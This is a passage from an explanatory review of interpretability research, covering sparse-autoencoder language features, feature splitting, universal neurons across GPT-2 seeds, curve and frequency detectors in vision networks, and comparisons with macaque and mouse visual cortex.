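This removes everything along the feature's direction, including contributions from other features that point partly the same or the opposite way. In the toy case, Hebrew text doesn't activate the Arabic feature, so setting that feature to zero would change nothing, but removing the Arabic direction after subtracting the baseline would lower the Hebrew feature from 1 to 0.75. Ablating a language's top two features still raised the loss much more on that language than on others, which is more impressive given these side effects.

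The size of the effect varied greatly between layers, and some "French" features were not specific to French. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and ablating it noticeably affected Spanish. In some layers, ablating both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. Each feature may partly compensate when the other is removed, as in the pair of digit neurons described earlier.

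In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to SAEs. They examined about two million features across the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, using 15 languages. To count as specific to one language, a feature had to fire on more than 10 per cent of that language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its examples, and its firing rate for every other language had to be less than half as high. 540 features met these criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers.

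The team suppressed each language feature by subtracting its direction, scaled by a fifth of its maximum activation, at every token. Perplexity rose mainly on the language whose features they suppressed. As a comparison, suppressing features that all 15 languages share raised perplexity in every language by 2 to 8 per cent. Adding the language features instead had little effect on their own language but could badly disrupt others. When the model wrote without a prompt, stronger boosts made both text in the target language and incoherent text more common.

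Suppressing SAE features had more isolated effects than suppressing LAPE's language neurons, which Andrylie and colleagues take as a sign that the features are less polysemantic. Some of the difference probably comes from how the features and neurons were selected, since a neuron could be assigned to several languages but a feature to only one. It would be fairer to compare the features with single-language neurons only.

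The features' labels can also be incomplete. GPT-4.1 described each feature from its 40 strongest examples, and it described one Thai feature as a detector for the word "Thailand". But to be selected, that feature had to fire in almost every Thai example, and few of those are likely to mention Thailand, so the label must describe its strongest activations but not most of the others. Another feature was classed as Japanese because it fires so often on Japanese text, but it also responds very strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words.

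### Dictionary size, random seeds and simpler methods

It is hard to regard any one feature as a basic part of the model if the number of features for the same kind of text depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found this dependence and call it feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had many more. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded primarily to the word "the" in different contexts.

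"Towards Monosemanticity" argues that when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, the splits follow real differences. Of the three base64 features, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit should be something other than a digit, and the digit feature does make digits less likely. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. On this view, a large dictionary adds detail to the coarse summary a small one gives.

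That is a good defence of the individual features but not of their total number. The 540 language features came from a dictionary of 131,072 features per layer, and a dictionary of a different size could give a different total. The dictionaries also don't capture everything the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a reconstruction from 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent.

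The evidence on random seeds is more limited. Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features from two transformers trained with different seeds, matching each feature in the first dictionary to its most correlated feature in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. The SAEs also had different seeds, so the effect of changing the SAE's seed alone can't be determined from this comparison.

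An SAE's features might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To check this, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. Much of the structure that the original SAE found must therefore come from the transformer's training.

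Simple methods can match SAEs on some tasks. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper whose title ends "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting how often each language's features fired. In Llama-3.2-1B, this method did slightly worse than fastText, a small and much older text classifier, and far better than counting language neurons. In Gemma 2, features and neurons were both broadly comparable to fastText, so features don't always have an advantage over neurons.

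A simple way to change a model's output language is to add the difference between two languages' average activations at every token. Deng and colleagues added it only where SAE features for the original language were active. Their method switched the language more often than the simple one in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and did less damage to other languages in 25. For Spanish in the larger Gemma model, the success rate rose from 82.2 to 96.2 per cent. But their method acted on three layers and the simple one on a single layer, because the simple method got worse with more. A fairer test of what the SAE contributes would use an ordinary language classifier to decide where to add the difference.

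Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for, such as one that responds to base64-encoded text, whereas a classifier needs a label in advance. This advantage matters less for language features, because both teams used labelled text to pick them out.

### Ten detectors or one orientation

Feature splitting is especially hard to interpret when the property is continuous. Curves can face any direction, so the ten curve neurons might represent ten features or ten samples of a single continuous variable, orientation. Fel and colleagues favoured the second interpretation after finding a loop of activations that covers every angle.

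In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters have passed since the last line break. The model needs this count to continue text with lines of fixed width. One feature fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors.

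The team then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. The sum of the ten features alone closely reproduced this curve, but with slight kinks near the features' directions. The kinks suggest that the dictionary is approximating a smoother curve and that those ten counts have no special role in the model.

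Interventions showed that the model uses the six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, and substituting the averages for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. These results fit both descriptions, because the ten features lie close to these six dimensions.

The continuous description makes a later step easier to understand. An attention head has to detect when the count is approaching the line's width, which the model represents on a similar curve. The head's weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Described with separate features, the same step becomes a long list of interactions between pairs of count and width features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. They also say that the geometric approach takes more of a researcher's time and is hard to apply when nobody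 knows the variable in advance. They suspected a curve only after noticing several features that fired at overlapping counts. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) on curved representations of other quantities, a model's estimates of a mean and a variance.

Gurnee and colleagues also mention that Gorton observed ripples in InceptionV1's curve features. In a rippled representation, the directions for two values become less alike as the values move apart, then somewhat more alike again. This happens when many values share a few dimensions. Both a continuous representation of orientation and many separate features in superposition would produce ripples, so the ripples don't show which of the two InceptionV1 has.

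For InceptionV1, the answer may differ between neurons and SAE features. The ten neurons are real parts of the network. Its weights fix their preferred angles, and the ReLU acts on each of them separately. An SAE's sparsity penalty, by contrast, favors adding features between them. In the example with neurons at 0 and 60 degrees, representing the curve at 30 degrees with one feature per neuron gives a penalty of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 times *λ*, while a single new direction halfway between them gives 0.99 times *λ*. If the dictionary is large enough, the SAE can therefore learn a new "curve detector" without any new information in the layer. This makes orientation a better candidate for what the layer represents than any particular set of angles.

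One could test this by training SAEs of several sizes on mixed3b and repeating the drawn-curve test. If the number of curve features kept rising and their angles shifted from one dictionary to the next, the features would be samples of a continuous variable. Stable angles would be harder to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues found similar count features in dictionaries of different sizes even though character count is nearly continuous. The model's count is also noisy, with a typical error of about five characters in the team's readings, which may limit how finely a dictionary can usefully divide it.

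## Whether the same units appear in other models

Most of the units described so far come from one trained network. If every network developed its own set, researchers would learn little about other models from months of work on InceptionV1's curve neurons. Olah and colleagues suspected that analogous features form in many models. In the strongest version of this hypothesis, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it to identify the units in each new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models that matter to society and hope those models stopped changing.

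A unit can recur in four senses, depending on what differs between the two systems:

- Seed: the same architecture learns from the same data, but training starts from different random weights.
- Architecture: a network with a different design develops the unit.
- Training data: the unit forms in a network that learned from other material, such as photographs of scenes instead of objects.
- Animals: a cell in a brain responds to the same thing.

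Evidence for one sense may not carry over to another. For example, a quirk of InceptionV1's design might produce a neuron that appears under every seed but in no other architecture.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Neurons have no fixed order, so neuron 379 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 379 in another. To find counterparts, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and look for neurons that fire on the same ones. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

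*r* = Σ (*a* − *μ*ₐ)(*b* − *μ*ᵦ) / √(Σ (*a* − *μ*ₐ)² × Σ (*b* − *μ*ᵦ)²),

where *a* and *b* are the two neurons' activations on the same token, *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens. Here are three invented neurons on six tokens:

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the first model | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
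| B, in the second model | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 |
| C, in the second model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |

For A and B, the numerator is 24 and the denominator is √(14 × 48) = 25.9, so the correlation is 0.93. B's activations are twice as large on average, but differences of scale don't affect correlation. B is therefore the better match for A.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used this method on copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. They credit earlier searches for common neurons, including those of Li and colleagues in 2015 and Dravid and colleagues in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). A search over tens of thousands of candidates will usually turn up a fairly high correlation somewhere, so they added a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of those neurons and searched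 again. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures).

If the best mixture had a correlation of 0.35 with neuron A, A's excess for that model would be 0.93 − 0.35 = 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its average excess is above 0.5, and they say there is no principled way to choose this threshold.

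The baseline makes this a test of individual neurons. If one model represents a feature with a single neuron and another spreads it over many, no neuron will match well, even though both models have the feature. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual axes. Finding few universal neurons is therefore weak evidence that two models represent different things.

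Matching neurons one at a time can also miss a whole family of neurons that two networks share. Suppose each network has ten curve neurons tuned to angles 36 degrees apart, and the angles in one network fall halfway between those in the other. Every neuron's nearest counterpart is then 18 degrees off. If the tuning curves are bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and most patches contain no curve, the correlation between nearest counterparts is about e^(−18²/(4 × 15²)) = 0.70. With a baseline of 0.3, the excess is 0.4, which is too low for any of the neurons to count as universal.

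The method can also match neurons that detect different things. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture could be highly correlated with a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies. Similarly, a neuron for Hindi and a neuron for Devanagari would match almost perfectly on a collection in which nearly all the Devanagari text was Hindi. A high correlation shows only that two neurons agree on the inputs the researchers used, so a match needs the same follow-up tests as any label.

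### GPT-2 from five seeds

Gurnee and colleagues compared one copy of GPT-2 medium with four others on 100 million tokens. Each copy has 98,304 feed-forward neurons, so each comparison involved about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small and with Pythia-160M, a small model from the family that contains the German and French neurons.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
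|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium even in absolute terms, which surprised the team. Size alone can't explain GPT-2 small's high share, because Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons but less than a third as many universal ones. The share varies a lot between models, so none of these figures can be taken as the rate for language models in general.

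A neuron with a good match in one copy of GPT-2 medium usually had one in the others. For the universal neurons, the best match in the most similar copy averaged only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

The team inspected the universal neurons by hand and found that most had a clear interpretation. Some respond to an individual letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. Others track how far into the text a token is.

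The team also grouped neurons by their effect on the output. Many neurons in the late layers raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens. For example, one neuron makes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, less likely. The neurons that suppress tokens typically come in later layers than those that promote them. A few neurons change how spread out the model's predictions are over the whole vocabulary, and others effectively switch an attention head off.

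The input to a universal neuron's activation function is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect if many of these neurons each respond to one particular feature. For other neurons, the input roughly follows a bell curve. Universal neurons also have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so neurons that have them are probably useful.

The share of universal neurons comes from a fixed rule that anyone can repeat, but the interpretations depend on people's judgement of examples, with the problems that involves. The letter neurons are the most relevant to this subject, but they respond to letters as tokens, which have no visible shape, so they have little in common with the units that respond to letters in images.

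### Whether universal neurons last through training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training and matched neurons on 5 million tokens at three checkpoints, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The table gives the share of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds.

| Threshold for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
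|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons were already there at the first checkpoint. Their count depends much more on the choice of threshold than on the stage of training, since each step of 0.1 in the threshold roughly halves it.

At a threshold of 0.5, the share is higher than the 4.2 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found in the same kind of model, but the two studies define universal neurons slightly differently. Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess across the other copies of the model, while Nandan and colleagues judge each pair of models separately. If a neuron has an excess of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 with four other copies, its average is 0.45, so Gurnee and colleagues would reject it. Nandan and colleagues would count it as universal in two of the four comparisons. The studies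 also used different amounts of text and models at different stages of training.

More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Only about 5 per cent of neurons were universal at any time, so chance can't explain this. Persistence was above 90 per cent in the last two of the model's 12 layers and lowest in the early middle layers. Still, if exactly 80 per cent of the first universal neurons remained universal at 300,000 steps, about a third of the universal neurons at that point would be new.

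A neuron can remain universal even if the inputs it responds to change. The test requires a good match in another model at each checkpoint, but the match can be a different neuron each time. If the match stays the same, both neurons could still change together as the models learn similar things in a similar order. Correlating each neuron's activations with its own at earlier checkpoints would show whether it still responds to the same inputs.

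Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. This appears to mean that the model could lose about 34,800 of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons with little effect on its predictions, which is hard to believe. In the dyslexia experiment on Qwen2-VL, removing a far smaller random share of the units was enough to damage reading.

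Comparing equal numbers of neurons, preferably with weights of similar size, would be more informative. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing a neuron with large weights is likely to do more damage whether or not other models have a counterpart.

These results don't show whether neurons keep their roles when developers train a finished model further, for example on a new language or to follow instructions. The checkpoints come from a single run on the same kind of text, whereas further training uses different material, which could change the neurons' roles. One could test this by selecting a language's neurons in the original model, switching off the same neurons in the retrained one, and checking whether performance still drops mainly in that language.

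### Curve detectors in other image networks

The researchers who studied InceptionV1's curve neurons report finding similar neurons in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. *Zoom In* shows feature visualisations of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

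These observations involve differences in seed, architecture and training data, but they are based on inspection. The team gives no count of the models examined or of the neurons in each, and doesn't report repeating the drawn-curve test on the other networks. A visualisation of a curve is reasonable evidence that a neuron responds to curves, but the work on InceptionV1 shows that it takes many more tests to establish what else the neuron does.

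Olah and colleagues write that, to properly demonstrate that models share features, researchers would first have to describe several features precisely and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then have to find the features across several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

The curve team had planned a third article in its series on curve detectors, comparing them across models. Distill, the online journal that published the series, lists nine articles in its wider collection on circuits, but only two are about curve detectors, one on the neurons' behaviour and one, *Curve Circuits*, on how they work. The best-known claim about the universality of curve detectors therefore lacks the detailed evidence that supports the claims about InceptionV1.

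The team incidentally observed combing, an extra response to short lines perpendicular to a curve, in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365. This strengthens the case that the models share the same units. Curves are such an obvious thing to detect that two networks might both detect them using quite different mechanisms, but unrelated mechanisms are less likely to share a peculiarity that nobody had predicted. The observation also slightly favours the idea that combing comes from how networks build curve detectors rather than from objects in the training images, such as wheels and clocks, although the scenes in Places365 contain those objects too.

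### High-low frequency detectors in other image networks

The evidence for high-low frequency detectors also includes weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 that resemble those in InceptionV1. Each is a single neuron, not a combination of neurons constructed to imitate the original. Their preferred directions vary somewhat between networks but cover the full circle in each one.

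The detectors also occur at nearly the same relative depth. They are 29 per cent of the way through the layers in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and 33 per cent in the two Inception networks. This suggests that they depend on a certain amount of earlier processing, though a few networks with related designs aren't enough to establish a rule.

The team then repeated its analysis of the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50. The two groups of earlier neurons that feed the detectors in InceptionV1, one for fine texture and one for coarse, appeared in all three networks. In each network, one of the two patterns the method found clearly represented fine texture and the other coarse, and their weights were again close to mirror images. Finding two patterns means little by itself, because the method always returns as many as the researchers request.

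This meets part of the standard that Olah and colleagues set, since it covers both a feature and the wiring behind it, though only one step of that wiring. The description of the other networks also doesn't include the rotated test images that the team used on InceptionV1. The evidence is even weaker for different training data. In a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the team found candidates for three directions, far short of a complete family.

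### Where language-specific neurons lie

Most comparisons of language-specific neurons concern their location. Tang and colleagues found them mainly in the first and last layers of LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. In Llama-3.1, they cluster in layers 17 to 28 (the 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers). In ParsBERT, the Persian model, they are most common in layer 2 and the top layers.

All of these models have a concentration of these neurons somewhere in the second half of their layers. That makes sense if many of the neurons help to choose the language of the next word, as the boosting experiments suggest. The early concentration is less consistent. The models may really differ, but the studies also compared different languages, and LAPE's results depend heavily on which languages are compared.

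Neurons in similar locations in two models don't necessarily correspond. Each model could have a thousand neurons for Hindi in its later layers, but one model's neurons could respond to common word endings and the other's to the script. Testing whether they correspond would require running both models on the same text and matching the neurons by activation, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

Comparing neurons across model families is harder than comparing them across models that differ only in random seed, because different families usually divide text into different tokens. If one model reads a word as one token and another reads it as three, their activations can't be matched token by token. Researchers could first average each neuron's activation over whole words or sentences. This would suit a neuron that fires throughout German text, but it would obscure the response of one that fires only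 at the start of a word.

Smaller models provide better evidence of counterparts. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found had a close match in a second transformer trained from a different random seed. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model and a much larger one both have a French neuron, but the larger model depends on its neuron far less.

The counts of universal neurons also come from small models. GPT-2 medium has roughly 350 million parameters, and the largest LLaMA-2 has about 200 times as many. Repeating the seed test at that scale would mean training the same model several times from scratch. Until someone does, the evidence that large language models develop the same language neurons is that similar methods give broadly similar results, which is much weaker evidence than a seed test could provide.

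### Curved shapes in the macaque brain

Neurons in area V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system, respond to curved parts of an object's outline. Many respond most strongly to a particular curvature at a particular position around the object's centre, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested whether units in AlexNet respond in the same way. They used the 362 white shapes on a black background that an earlier study had shown to macaques.

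Each unit's responses were fitted with a model that multiplies two bell curves, one for curvature and one for angular position around the centre. One unit in AlexNet's second layer preferred a sharp point at 135 degrees, and its position curve had a standard deviation of 23 degrees. Moving the point 23 degrees away would lower the predicted response to e^(−1/2), or 61 per cent, of its peak. If the curvature were also off by one standard deviation, the predicted response would fall to 37 per cent of its peak (0.61 × 0.61).

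The predictions for this unit had a correlation of 0.78 with its actual responses, about as good as for the best of the 109 V4 neurons compared. Many other AlexNet units also had fits in the V4 range. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the top of the V4 range, so the resemblance comes largely from training.

Although the second-layer unit fit well at one location, it responded to different shapes, still strongly, when Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left. The correlation between its responses at the two locations was close to zero. V4 neurons largely keep their preferences when a shape moves, and only AlexNet's last four layers matched them in this.

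In photographs, the most V4-like units in the second layer responded to lines and textures, whether or not these belonged to an object's edge. Some of those in the middle layers responded to parts of outlines, such as the underside of a dog's paw. The most V4-like unit overall was in the second-to-last layer and responded best to starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears. The most V4-like units in that layer responded four to five times as strongly to photographs as to the plain shapes, so they were responding to more than outline.

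These results make it hard to treat V4 neurons as the animal version of InceptionV1's curve detectors. A plain drawn arc at the right angle is enough to strongly excite a curve detector, whereas the response of a typical V4 neuron in this study depends on where the curve is relative to the rest of the object. The two are related, and the network may well build responses like those in V4 from something like curve detectors, but the fact that both respond to curves is not enough to establish a match.

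Pospisil and colleagues also used single AlexNet units to predict the responses of individual V4 neurons. The best unit did better than the two-bell-curve model for 53 of the 109 neurons and worse for 56, though most of the differences were not significant. They tested the predictions on responses held out from the fitting, so having 22,096 units to choose from doesn't by itself explain the result. The result is impressive for a network trained only to classify photographs, but it shows only how well a unit predicts a neuron's responses to 362 shapes, and the two could still differ in all other respects.

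Predicting a neuron's responses from a whole network gives even less direct evidence of matching units, because the prediction combines many features and can succeed even if no single unit resembles the neuron. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 convolutional networks trained on different tasks and found that features from classification networks best predicted the responses of V4 neurons.

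### Frequency contrasts in the mouse brain

High-low frequency detectors are a better test of universality in animals than curve detectors, because biologists already knew about curve-selective cells. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a feature previously known only from artificial networks. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

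Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice. They showed the animals 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the trained model to compute 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85 per cent or more of its maximum. This is close to feature visualisation with a diversity term, applied to a living neuron instead of a unit in an artificial network.

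For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same in all 20 images, while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. The changing part contained finer detail than the fixed part for 77 per cent of the neurons, and the reverse was true for only 5 per cent.

The team showed the computed images to the same mice the next day. On average, the neurons responded to them 75 per cent as strongly as to their single best image, below the predicted 85 per cent. They also built images from the two-part description, with one fixed region and one filled with random pieces of texture. These worked 86 per cent as well as the originals. Images made entirely of texture worked only 31 per cent as well, which is good evidence that the division into two parts is real.

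Ding and colleagues tested whether the cells respond to the edges of objects by replacing the bird and the background in photographs of birds with different striped patterns. Almost every neuron responded most strongly to an image that contained a boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39 per cent of neurons, in both frequency and orientation for 38 per cent, and in orientation alone for 22 per cent. By contrast, most simulated cells of the two classical types responded most strongly to a single pattern.

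Ding and colleagues say that the mouse cells they studied closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. In InceptionV1, however, the coarse side of a detector draws on neurons that respond to low frequencies in general, at any angle, whereas the mouse cells respond best to a specific pattern there. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs cut their response to 55 per cent.

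The frequency result also depends more on the model than the two-part result does. The researchers ran the striped birds only through their predictive network and didn't show them to the mice. That network is itself convolutional, so if such networks naturally tend to represent frequency contrasts, some of the preference could come from the network instead of the cell. The recordings in mice reduce this concern because the computed images did excite the real neurons, but they don't test frequency separately.

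This also isn't quite the successful prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Ding and colleagues weren't testing a prediction from InceptionV1, and the idea was already in circulation. In 2020, Olah's team thanked Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's colleagues, for discussing connections with neuroscience. But the method didn't require anyone to look for frequency contrasts, so it's less likely that the researchers found them only because they expected to.

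A more direct comparison would use the stimuli from the InceptionV1 study, with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Rotating them in front of a mouse would show whether each cell prefers one direction and whether the cells together cover all directions. Varying the coarse pattern while keeping its frequency fixed would show whether the cells respond to low frequency in general or only to one preferred pattern.
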